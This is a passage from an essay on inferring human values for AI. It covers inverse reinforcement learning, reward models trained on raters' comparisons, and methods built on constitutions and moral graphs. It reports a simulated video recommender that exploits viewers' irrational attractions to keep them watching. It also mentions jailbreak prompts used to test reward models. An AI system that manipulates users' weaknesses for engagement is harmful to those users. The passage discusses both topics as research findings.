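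Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example in which the missing information is a matter of fact. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair. The rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see whether her decision depended on the odds or on Bob's manner, we would know which she wanted. They add that this works only if we can tell what the parts of her reasoning refer to, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled program. That is a serious scientific difficulty, but solving it wouldn't require anyone to judge which of the two she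 ought to want.

So I don't think they are right to present the theorem as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They treat a person's rewards as an "ought", but that Nora likes cake is a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't establish it. The theorem proves that facts about a person's behaviour don't determine the facts about what that person wants.

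Deciding which of the things that move a person belong to her reward function is again a normative question. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong discusses anchoring, in which people who have just heard a high but irrelevant number offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one. Suppose instead that the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented ones offer more. In a third case, the seller does this while the exchange is being broadcast. Armstrong would classify the first effect as a bias and the last as perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. The offers might change by exactly the same amount in all three cases, but we judge differently whether it is sensible to respond to a random number, a compliment or a public insult. He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter, which is very close to Broome's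 point about Maurice and his two ways of staying at home.

One reader replied to the essay that somebody might enjoy anchoring on numbers, in which case she would be spending the extra money on a pleasure. The reader's solution is that we need psychology to find out what sorts of things people care about. That would be enough to show that hardly anyone cares about random numbers. To conclude that a helper should therefore ignore their influence, we also need the rule, which isn't part of psychology, that only what a person cares about counts. It is a very modest rule, and I would accept it.

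The simulation in Gorman and Armstrong's paper shows how much can depend on the classification. A system recommends one video a day from a choice of a thousand. Five features of each video, such as its genre and storyline, appeal to the viewer's preferences, and five others, such as cliff-hangers, exploit her irrationalities. If Δ_R and Δ_p are the distances between the video and the viewer on these two sets of features, the chance that she watches to the end is

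e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

A system that knows both sets and tries only to keep people watching succeeds about 77% of the time, but each video leaves the viewer about 2.4 points worse off than if she had done something else. One that picks the video she would like best keeps her watching only 46% of the time, but leaves her about 3 points better off.

The formula treats the two distances identically. If we swapped the labels, calling storylines the irrational attraction and cliff-hangers the real one, the viewing figures would stay the same, but the verdict on the two systems could change. Gorman and Armstrong stipulate that the attraction of cliff-hangers is irrational, which is reasonable in a simulation, though a viewer who loves suspense would question who made that choice.

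### How people manage it, and whether more data would help

People work out what others want all the time, and usually agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann find this remarkable in light of their theorem. They explain it by saying that people classify emotions, biases and rational behaviour in roughly the same ways, so they start from similar assumptions. They propose to train programs to classify these things as people do. If this worked, nobody would have to write the assumptions down one by one, but the program would also learn the mistakes people share. For example, if a community regarded every woman without children as secretly unhappy, its judgments would be very consistent, and a program trained on them would learn the same error.

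*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic. It denies that human values are irreducibly complex, since many of them are instrumental. People who value being vaccinated against flu, for example, usually do so because they value not having flu. Once an observer knows a person's more basic value, he can infer many others, including how that person would regard a catastrophe that nobody has yet experienced or mentioned. This explains why people can predict one another's wants from little evidence. The argument doesn't contradict the theorem, because inferring that someone wants to avoid flu from the fact that she values the vaccine assumes that she takes sensible steps towards what she wants. Without that assumption, getting vaccinated would also be compatible with wanting to be ill.

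Inferring people's goals also works in everyday situations because what people choose, what they say and what they later regret tend to agree. *Why we need a theory of human values* warns that these could all conflict in extreme and unprecedented situations. In the pension default example, an ordinary form was enough to produce a mild conflict of this kind.

More data can help an observer who assumes that a person brings the same biases to different tasks, but only if the observer already knows what the person wants in at least one of them. Suppose we know that Nora wants £10 more than £5, and we see her take the £10. If she uses the same planner at lunch, she isn't perverse there either, and her choice of cake is evidence that she likes cake. If we didn't know what she wanted in any task, we could watch her choose money, coats and holidays for the rest of her life, and her behaviour would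 still fit the hypothesis that she hated everything she chose and failed every time to avoid it. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann say that watching someone in more environments, which resolves some other kinds of ambiguity, doesn't resolve the kind they describe.

According to Skalse and Abate, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the rewards from data in two separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Owain Evans and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. Their simulated agents walked around a small grid looking for a vegetarian café, a doughnut shop or a noodle bar, and a nearby doughnut shop diverted some of them from their plans. The program inferred both the agents' tastes and their weaknesses fairly well, but it considered only six planners, none of them perverse. Even then, it could sometimes conclude only that either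 an agent's choices were very noisy or the agent didn't foresee its own temptations. Armstrong and Mindermann note the limited set of planners without criticising it, because any inference requires leaving some planners out.

### What each assumption buys

Most practical methods leave out nearly all of them, by assuming that people are close to rational. The strictest version assumes that they always choose the best option. A popular alternative, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better options more often:

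P(cake) = e^(bR(cake)) ÷ (e^(bR(cake)) + e^(bR(fruit))),

where b measures how reliable the person is. If Nora takes cake 73% of the time, then b × (R(cake) − R(fruit)) is about 1. So she likes cake better, which is a definite answer where the theorem allowed none. How much better remains open unless someone fixes b, because a large difference with unreliable choices looks just like a small difference with reliable ones.

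The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. A recruit might prefer to join the pension plan by the same margin, but leave the form in a drawer for a year. If the model counts each month as a separate choice, the chance of her staying out all twelve times is about one in seven million. The model therefore treats her inertia as overwhelming evidence that she doesn't want a pension.

Even an observer who has exactly the right planner can't recover the rewards completely. Suppose a commuter goes from home to the station and then to the office. She might get a reward of 10 for the second leg only, or she might get 4 for going to the station, 6 for going on to the office, and −4 for turning back home. Every trip that ends at home or at the office has the same total either way, so both sets of rewards predict the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains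 that, in general, behaviour determines the reward function only up to adjustments of this kind. One can assign a number to each state, then add to each reward the number for the state a person leaves and subtract the expected number for the next state, without changing what she does. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings and adds that rewards in situations that never arise are also unconstrained.

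The adjustment is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If a flood turns everyone back on the way to the station, an assistant using the second account would still count setting out as worth 4 points to the commuter, and might send her into the rain every ten minutes even though she can't get there. Observing her in several environments can prevent this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that brings together methods from economics and computer science, cites a proof that if the effects of actions differ enough between the environments, the inferred rewards will transfer to new ones, even though they are still not fully identified. However, this guarantee applies only when the observer already knows the person's planner.

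Recent work relaxes the assumption of near-rationality in several ways, and in each case we can see what the new assumption makes possible.

- Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who start out badly and improve, like a newcomer who tries everything in the canteen before settling on a favourite. They assume either that the person's average shortfall from the best choice disappears in the long run, or that her behaviour approaches Boltzmann rationality. For some methods of inference they prove guarantees, and in other cases they prove that no guarantee is possible.
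- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lets everybody be imperfect, provided that someone declares how imperfect. Suppose we declare that Nora's choice of cake costs her at most 0.5. Then fruit can be better than cake by no more than 0.5, and we can discard every reward function that says otherwise. With a limit of 0 we learn that cake is at least as good. With a limit of 2, the widest gap the scale allows, we learn nothing, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem again.
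- *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes that some of the players are approximately optimal. It finds that exact rewards may be impossible to recover from one fixed pair of policies, and aims instead for rewards that preserve how a player would respond to the others. This is enough to anticipate her moves, though not necessarily to do her any good.

All three assume that we know what the person believes, but Nora might take the cake because she thinks the fruit is made of wax. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the premise that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about the world. It aims to work out which actions remain possible given that uncertainty, without first settling on a single set of beliefs.

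No model of human choice will be exactly right, and how much damage a slightly wrong one does depends on the kind of error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error. If Nora takes fruit even once, a model that allows no mistakes implies that she likes both desserts equally. Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds of error, in the sense that the inferred rewards still lead to the right behaviour. As long as Nora takes the better dessert more often than the worse one, the model will rank them correctly, whatever the pattern of her lapses.

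But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), in which Skalse and Abate measure how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones, concludes that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the result. This could happen when choices are close. If Nora would take cake 50.5% of the time, and the waiter's habit of putting the fruit nearer lowers this to 49.5%, a model that ignores the waiter would infer that she prefers fruit. Lawrence Chan and colleagues, whom Skalse and Abate cite, confirmed experimentally that wrong models can produce large errors, but also found that better models reduce them.

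Skalse and Abate show that the standard models are also not robust to a wrong discount rate, the rate at which a person gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose cake is worth 10 to Nora tonight, and the better health from eating fruit is worth 15 to her next year. If she halves the value of anything a year away, the fruit is worth 7.5 now and she takes the cake. A program that assumed she took off only a tenth would infer that her health next year was worth less than about 11 to her, and would undervalue her health whenever it planned for her.

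Psychologists could correct the program by measuring how steeply she discounts. They would also have to specify whether the discounting belongs to the planner or to her reward function, since the measured rate is the same in both cases. If it belongs to the planner, her impatience is a failing, and an assistant should help her eat the fruit. If it belongs to her reward function, her impatience is how she wants to live, and the assistant should bring her the cake.

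## Training language models: ratings of answers compared with stated reasons

Nora's assistant could avoid some of this guesswork by describing two dinners and asking which she would rather have. Companies train chatbots in a similar way. A language model writes two answers to the same request, or prompt, and a person, or rater, picks the better one. The company uses many thousands of these picks to adjust the model to write more answers like the ones raters choose. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

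It usually relies on a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The scores predict raters' picks by the Boltzmann formula from Nora's desserts, with the reliability b fixed at 1. Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead predicts that 88% of raters will pick the higher-scoring answer. The company trains the reward model to give scores that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible under the formula. It then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and adjust the language model directly, but they still need the ratings.

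### What the raters are told to judge

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to pick a lock. One answer explains how and the other declines. A rater asked for the more helpful answer picks the first, but she may pick the second if asked for the less harmful one. Her opinion of lock-picking hasn't changed, so the difference comes from whoever wrote her instructions.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's instructions or identity. They tested its effect using a public set of ratings from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged which answer was more helpful and honest in half of the comparisons, and which was less harmful in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole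 set. They then gave all three models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

| Ratings used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

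The second reward model rarely scores a harmful answer higher, but it identifies helpful answers no better than chance. The third model's results fall between those of the other two because its scores mix two standards. Combining the two sets of ratings made usefulness outweigh harm in a quarter of these cases, although nobody had decided that it should.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. An answer gets a wide range if its ratings conflict. They then judge each answer by the bottom of its range. In the better of their two versions, this reduced the share of harmful answers scored higher to 13.4%, with little loss in recognising helpful ones. This rule is sensible for instructions on making weapons, but it would also count against a frank answer about contraception if a minority of raters objected. Whoever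 adopts it therefore has to decide which objections deserve that much weight.

The instructions also make it doubtful that ratings are preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that current techniques confuse judgements about a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences. A rater who marks the refusal as less harmful has applied a standard somebody gave her, and she may still wish the chatbot had explained the lock.

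The choice of prompts also matters. If a company collects no ratings of conversations with bereaved people, the reward model must score answers to such users by generalizing from ratings of other conversations.

### How a majority's favourite can lose

Raters can also disagree when they follow the same instructions. Suppose a man asks for an opinion of his novel. Answer A tells him plainly that it needs rewriting, B tells him so gently, and C only praises it. Sixty percent of the raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The company shows each of the three pairs of answers equally often and fits a reward model to the results.

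The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The chatbot therefore learns to give B, the gentle answer, although a majority prefers the plain answer to each of the other two.

| Pair | Raters who pick the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can reproduce all three results, because each answer has only one score. The best fit instead matches each answer's total across its two comparisons. A's total is 120 in both columns, and B's is 140. B's results are 40% against A and 100% against C, while the model predicts 58% and 82%. B ranks first because every rater prefers it to C.

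Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the company draws pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited ratings and lets the reward model assign any scores, the scores rank the answers by Borda count. This old voting rule ranks each option by the average share of people who prefer it to another option. Here the averages are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C.

B is a defensible winner, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of the raters rank A last. A council that wanted to avoid bitter losers might deliberately choose the Borda count, or it might choose a run-off or a series of straight votes for other reasons. But an engineer who fits a reward model in the usual way adopts the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it.

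The result also depends on C, an answer that nobody wants. Without C, raters compare only A and B, and A wins with 60%. If the company keeps C but never shows raters B and C as a pair, A again comes first, about 0.4 points ahead of both B and C. So whoever chooses which answers raters compare can change the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

Raters could also change the result by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and their favourite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known for rewarding such misreporting.

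None of these totals reflects how much anyone cares. In an example from the same researchers, a company builds a chatbot that advises college applicants and asks its customers whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families in the United States. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Suppose the information is worth −1 to each of the 80% who are well off and 10 to each of the 20% who are not. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so including it does more good than leaving it out, even though 80% of raters vote against it.

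If the differences between raters are only random noise, and the noise is the same for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can recover the average in every case, however many ratings it has. The company could ask students how much the information matters to them, but it would then need to compare one student's 10 with another's −1, a comparison Robbins placed outside science. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

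### What researchers mean by "values"

Researchers often describe this kind of work as aligning AI with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers mean by "values". They began with four highly cited papers, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. At least two of five annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

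By their count, 79% of the papers did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied openly or implicitly on maximising utility. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not name a group whose values an AI system should follow.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, and 84.2% of the time on maximising utility. They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but two people who each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers would agree about 67% of the time. Agreement was 51% on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, and 52.8% on whether its description of values is "thin" or "thick". Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85% overall, but the fifteen figures in their table average about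 70%.

Their figures on raters have a similar problem. They report that only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77% of the papers with human raters left it out. If the 29 papers were the other 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

The sample also favours the result, because at least three of the four starting papers are about training with human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the prevalence of utility maximisation is unsurprising because it is inherent in this kind of training. Their review shows how researchers in one influential line of work discussed values up to 2024.

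Researchers differ in how openly they state the normative assumptions behind training on human feedback. Jan Leike and colleagues claimed in 2018 that their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that it received enough feedback. Long Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on ratings, wrote in 2022 that they had aligned it with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own raters and researchers. Their statement doesn't explain why those people should decide, but it does identify whose judgement the model follows.

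### Preferences as the result of something else

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the field is wrong to start value specification from preferences, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They observe that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, liking it more, or judging it better overall. Under any of these meanings, a reward model that lacks the reasons behind people's preferences has little basis for scoring answers to a new kind of request.

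They propose to describe a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. A rater first evaluates each reply to the novelist by several standards, such as honesty and kindness. She then commensurates the results by working out how much unkindness a given amount of honesty is worth in this situation, and finally she decides. Two raters who both pick B may have evaluated the replies differently, or evaluated them alike but made different trade-offs.

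The middle stage can fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to emigrate, but it may not. A rater who is similarly unable to rank two answers still has to choose one. If such raters choose at random, the reward model gives both answers the same score, just as it would if everybody thought them equally good.

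A defender of utility functions could let the function take honesty and kindness as inputs and learn their weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but object that using a weighted sum means assuming people can always trade one value off against another. They also object to treating helpfulness as a feature that one can read off an answer, like its length, because judging helpfulness requires working out what the person was trying to do and whether the answer got them closer to it.

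They propose that an AI system should meet the norms that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy anybody's total preferences. The people the system affects should negotiate those norms. The proposal fits the lock-picking case well, since we don't expect a librarian to do whatever the average visitor would like. It still requires a view about who counts as affected and what makes a negotiation fair, so it openly replaces one normative theory with another.

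Edelman and colleagues develop this idea into what they call thick models of value. Such a model restricts what can count as a value, as a grammar does for sentences, and records how values support one another. They want the model to separate values from fads and addictions, represent goods that people share, and carry over to new situations. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

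Edelman and colleagues also say that it need not impose any particular vision of how to live. The comparison with grammar supports them only up to a point. A grammar can reject a sentence regardless of whether it is true, but a model that accepts friendship as a value and rejects compulsive scrolling depends on a judgement about scrolling. They can answer that they rely on what the person would endorse on reflection. This is a modest theory, much the same as the one Gauthier used to defend preferences.

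### Interviewing 500 Americans

The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who all later worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, designed and tested it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Their project was part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI and draws on Taylor's account of how people judge their own desires. They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, a woman looking for a restaurant where she can renew an old friendship wants it to be open and quiet enough for a proper talk, but only the second criterion reflects what she cherishes.

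In one of their test questions, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked a chatbot what she should do. A participant who chose this question went through the following steps.

1. GPT-4, the language model behind the interviews, asked the participant what a chatbot should consider when it answers the girl.
2. If the participant replied with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the program asked what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then asked what they, or that person, had paid attention to at the time.
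3. The program dropped criteria that were merely instrumental and put the others on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. The participant could edit the card. One criterion from these interviews was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. Another was whether it could encourage her to make her own choice without pushing an agenda.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who had lived by one card and moved on to another. The participant read three of them and said whether each person had become wiser.
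5. If a majority agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second for that type of situation. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with something else that matters.

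To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A card scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from cards that score highly themselves. So if one participant considers A wiser than B and another considers D wiser than A, the first vote also raises D's score. This assumes that "wiser" is transitive, which the researchers have checked only over a single step.

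The choice of rule matters as much here as it did for the reward model. Suppose the three replies to the novelist were values cards, and participants were split in the same proportions over which were wiser. Majorities would produce arrows from B to A, from C to A and from C to B, so PageRank would put A first, even though B won the ratings with the same opinions.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation, using three deliberately divisive questions. The typical participant took 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. The researchers also showed each person their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their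 card's position was fair.

That is an impressive result for a question about abortion, though the people who designed the method also ran the study, and they asked participants where their own card was placed. It doesn't follow that 89% would approve of advice from a chatbot trained on the graph. The researchers had not yet trained such a model and didn't know whether users would like it.

Participants may also have been swayed by GPT-4, which the researchers instructed to write each story so that the move from one value to the other looked like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the votes and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by writing a second story for each pair, with the move reversed, and counting how many participants approve of both.

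In 60 conversations, the participant said that she had had an abortion or considered one. The value these women expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. As votes came in, the card for this value rose to the top of the PageRank order, but it fell slightly when the researchers ranked cards by vote count alone. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can bring out experts' values without anyone having to name the experts. However, the result concerns one card on one question, and it supports their conclusion only if we already think that having faced the decision makes someone an expert on it.

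The method's designers state most of its normative theory. A value has to be personal, non-instrumental and rooted in what someone attends to when choosing. This definition excludes statements that aim to justify one political arrangement over another, which the researchers class as ideological. This exclusion may explain why there was so little conflict. A man who believes that abortion is murder and a woman who believes it is a right can both approve of advising the girl to talk to someone wise, but the record omits the claim on which they disagree. The researchers reply that such conflicts are often illusory, and that people who opened with slogans were as likely as anyone to say that their card expressed what they cared about. This suggests that the cards were accurate, but someone can recognise himself in a card and still think it leaves out the most important thing he said.

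### One rating and several possible reasons

A simpler way to collect reasons is to ask raters why they chose as they did. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can help. In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In the first answer, the assistant apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase the concern in English. In the second, which is longer, it says it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The rater preferred the second answer.

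A program that saw only this rating might conclude that people like longer answers, or answers that name the words the chatbot can't interpret. The rater's explanation was about tone; they found the first answer a little snarky and its request for English dismissive. A chatbot trained to be long-winded and one trained to be courteous would both satisfy the rating, but they would respond very differently to someone who asked for the time.

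Bell and colleagues work with constitutions, lists of written principles for training a language model. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses a language model to turn each rater's reason into a general principle. It then groups similar principles, summarises each group, and keeps the five summaries that best predict the original ratings. The other five principles in their ten-point constitution come from a separate survey, in which people described in their own words how AI should behave in general. For comparison, they built a constitution with an older method that infers all ten principles from ratings alone.

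They recruited 101 people online and divided them between two surveys. In the first, 51 people compared the two constitutions as wholes.

| Question | Preferred the new constitution | Preferred the older method's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer for yourself? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |

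In the second survey, the other 50 people each rated six principles separately, without knowing which list they came from, and the advantage disappeared. When asked about personal use, people gave the new constitution's principles an average agreement of 4.44 out of 5 and the older method's 4.57, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clearest gap was in fairness, where the principles inferred from ratings alone scored 4.33 and the new constitution's scored 4.08. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution by how its principles work together. For example, ten rules about clear writing may make a poor constitution even if no one objects to any of them.

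The researchers then trained a small language model on each constitution. The model with the new constitution scored 62.4% on a test of general knowledge and 42.3% on a test of social bias, and the other model scored 62.1% and 42.7%. Neither difference means much. The models differed more on 100 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, where the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model with the new constitution and 37% of those from the other. They classified the answers themselves, so an independent check would be useful.

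However, the comparison doesn't show what the reasons contributed. Unlike the old constitution, the new one uses raters' reasons and takes half its content from the survey about AI in general. The survey probably explains much of the preference for the new constitution. Only 2.5% of the raters' reasons mentioned safety and 0.7% mentioned fairness, compared with 10.7% and 11.5% of the survey answers. All 70 comments that cited safety, ethics or fairness when comparing the constitutions came from people who preferred the new one. To isolate the effect of reasons, Bell and colleagues would have to compare ten principles inferred from ratings alone with ten inferred from the same ratings and the reasons for them.

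Their explanation of the difference between the two sources is convincing in itself. A rater who compares two polite answers about holiday plans has no need to mention violence, and raters have no cause to object to slurs if the model already avoids them. Reasons for ratings can cover only what the prompts and answers bring up, so collecting more reasons would not fill this gap.

The method also uses the ratings to select which reasons to keep. A principle's score is the number of ratings it predicts correctly, divided by nine more than the number of ratings to which it is relevant. A principle about suicidal users that was relevant ten times and right nine times would score 9 ÷ 19 = 0.47. A principle in favour of neat paragraphs that was relevant 1,000 times and right 600 times would rank higher, with a score of 600 ÷ 1,009 = 0.59. The extra nine penalises principles that rarely apply, which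 is reasonable for summarising the ratings but a poor way to decide what matters most. Bell and colleagues say that such scores don't amount to support from the people concerned, who should discuss and ratify any constitution before a company uses it.

### Whether people know their own reasons

All of this assumes that the reasons people give are worth collecting. The rater may have disliked the first answer before she could say why, and then looked for a reason to write down.

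In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) offer a theory on which this would be common. They propose that people mostly act by continuing familiar patterns, without calculating costs and benefits, and that many of the norms they follow are hard to put into words. Most of us know when a stranger is standing too close, but few could state the correct distance. The theory would explain why people enforce norms consistently but struggle to give reasons for them. Leibo and colleagues also regard standards of justification as norms, which vary between communities. If so, a rater who has to explain herself may write whatever her community accepts as a good reason. The paper makes this worry plausible but doesn't test it on raters.

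In practice, people's choices sometimes don't match the reasons they give. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used a survey in which 1,376 people advised a Dutch municipality on energy policy. Each person divided 100 points among six options and could explain the division in writing, and 876 gave at least one explanation. A person's choices and reasons conflict if, for example, they support an option that the researchers associate with sustainability but mention only saving money.

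Liscio and colleagues compared five ways of estimating people's values from their choices and the explanations they gave for them. When the two conflict, three of the methods give priority to the explanations. The researchers justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is to be disposed to treat it as a reason when deliberating. They found that dealing with the conflicts brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators. But this agreement doesn't establish what the participants valued, because evaluators who read the same explanations can be misled by the same rationalisations. The researchers note that a conflict may also come from software misreading an explanation, or from a gap between what people value and what they do. They would prefer to ask participants about the conflicts where possible.

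Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a partial defence in a footnote, arguing that even if reasons don't usually cause our actions, they can still justify them, and an assistant can use them to act on justified grounds. They are right that a reason can justify without causing. If the first answer really was dismissive, that is a reason to avoid such answers, whether or not it influenced the rater. But stated reasons then lose part of their appeal, because a reason that did not influence the rater is weaker evidence of what she cares about, and somebody else has to judge whether it is a good reason.

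Researchers can use ratings to check whether a rater's stated reasons are the real ones. They could remove the words "in English" from the first answer, soften its opening and show it to the rater again. If she now likes it as much as the second, tone probably did matter to her. If she still prefers the second, she may have wanted the extra detail. The stated reasons help the researchers choose which comparison to make, and the comparison can show that a reason was an afterthought. A company would need to collect both ratings and reasons to make this check.

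### Principles that companies publish

Some companies also write their own principles. In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, a language model uses a written constitution to criticise and revise its answers, and then to choose between pairs of answers in place of human raters. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Edelman and colleagues class both as "values-as-text", meaning statements in ordinary language that leave open what values are and how they are structured.

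Written principles are in one respect a large advance on a reward model, because anyone can read a principle and dispute it, which nobody can do with one of a reward model's millions of fitted numbers. A principle that a chatbot should respect a user's choices implies a view about whose judgement counts. That view is a normative theory in the modest sense, even if the principle's author has no account of what a value is, so the charge that such texts lack a theory of value is weaker than it sounds.

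A better criticism is that a list of principles can leave the hard decisions to the model. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a parent whose son doesn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. They had Claude 2.1, an earlier Anthropic model, select the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn of the conversation. One principle was to avoid giving an impression of medical authority. Another was to prefer the answer that most encouraged "life, liberty, and personal security". It is hard to say whether the second favours the boy's wish to stop or his doctor's advice to continue, and the list doesn't specify which principle takes priority.

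Asking the public to write the principles doesn't necessarily help. In the Collective Constitutional AI exercise, people proposed statements and voted on them. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the statements that emerged included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun." Almost anybody can agree with the first because it leaves open what the right thing is, so votes for it reveal very little about people's values.

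Companies revise these documents, so a criticism of Claude 2.1's constitution applies to the current Claude constitution only if the same gaps remain. Readers can use the disclosure claim to check either that text or the Model Spec. The document should state which principle takes priority when two conflict and why, so that someone who rejects the reason can argue with it. A document that ranks safety above helpfulness without explaining why leaves out the theory behind the rule. The document should also state who chose the principles and why they were entitled to choose them.

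If a model is also trained on ratings, even a document that passed this test would disclose only part of what shapes the model. As the lock-picker, the bereaved and the novelist show, the chatbot's behaviour can depend on the raters' instructions, the choice of prompts and the rule for combining ratings when raters disagree, none of which a list of principles has to mention. This matters to customers. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic to help give people access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI aligns its models with human values, a claim that nobody had independently evaluated. To evaluate that claim, an archivist would need the constitution, the ratings and the raters' instructions.

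## National well-being statistics: choosing the questions and stating the values behind them

The archivist would find a national well-being statistic easier to check, since statistical offices usually publish their questions, samples and methods. They are less likely to explain why they asked about some parts of life and not others. That choice can determine whether a country seems to be doing well, because the figures reflect only what the offices chose to measure.

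For decades governments relied mainly on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces. GDP weights goods by their prices, which economists justify by appealing to preferences. If a coffee costs £3 and a bun £1.50, a shopper who buys some of both must value one more coffee about as much as two more buns, or she would buy more of one and less of the other. But much of what people care about has no price. In *Measuring what matters* (2011), Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives the example of a man whose ironing adds to GDP only if he pays someone else to do it.

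### A list of 136 things that might matter

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, a paper that reached its final form in 2014, propose an index that works in a similar way but has aspects of life in place of goods. If w₁ is a person's health, w₂ her friendships and so on, the change in her index is

m₁Δw₁ + m₂Δw₂ + …

where Δw is the change in an aspect and m is its marginal utility, meaning how much a little more of it is worth to her compared with a little more of the others. Health and friendship have no prices, so the researchers find the weights by asking people to choose. The weights hold only for fairly small changes, since someone who has lost most of her health may care about it more than she did before.

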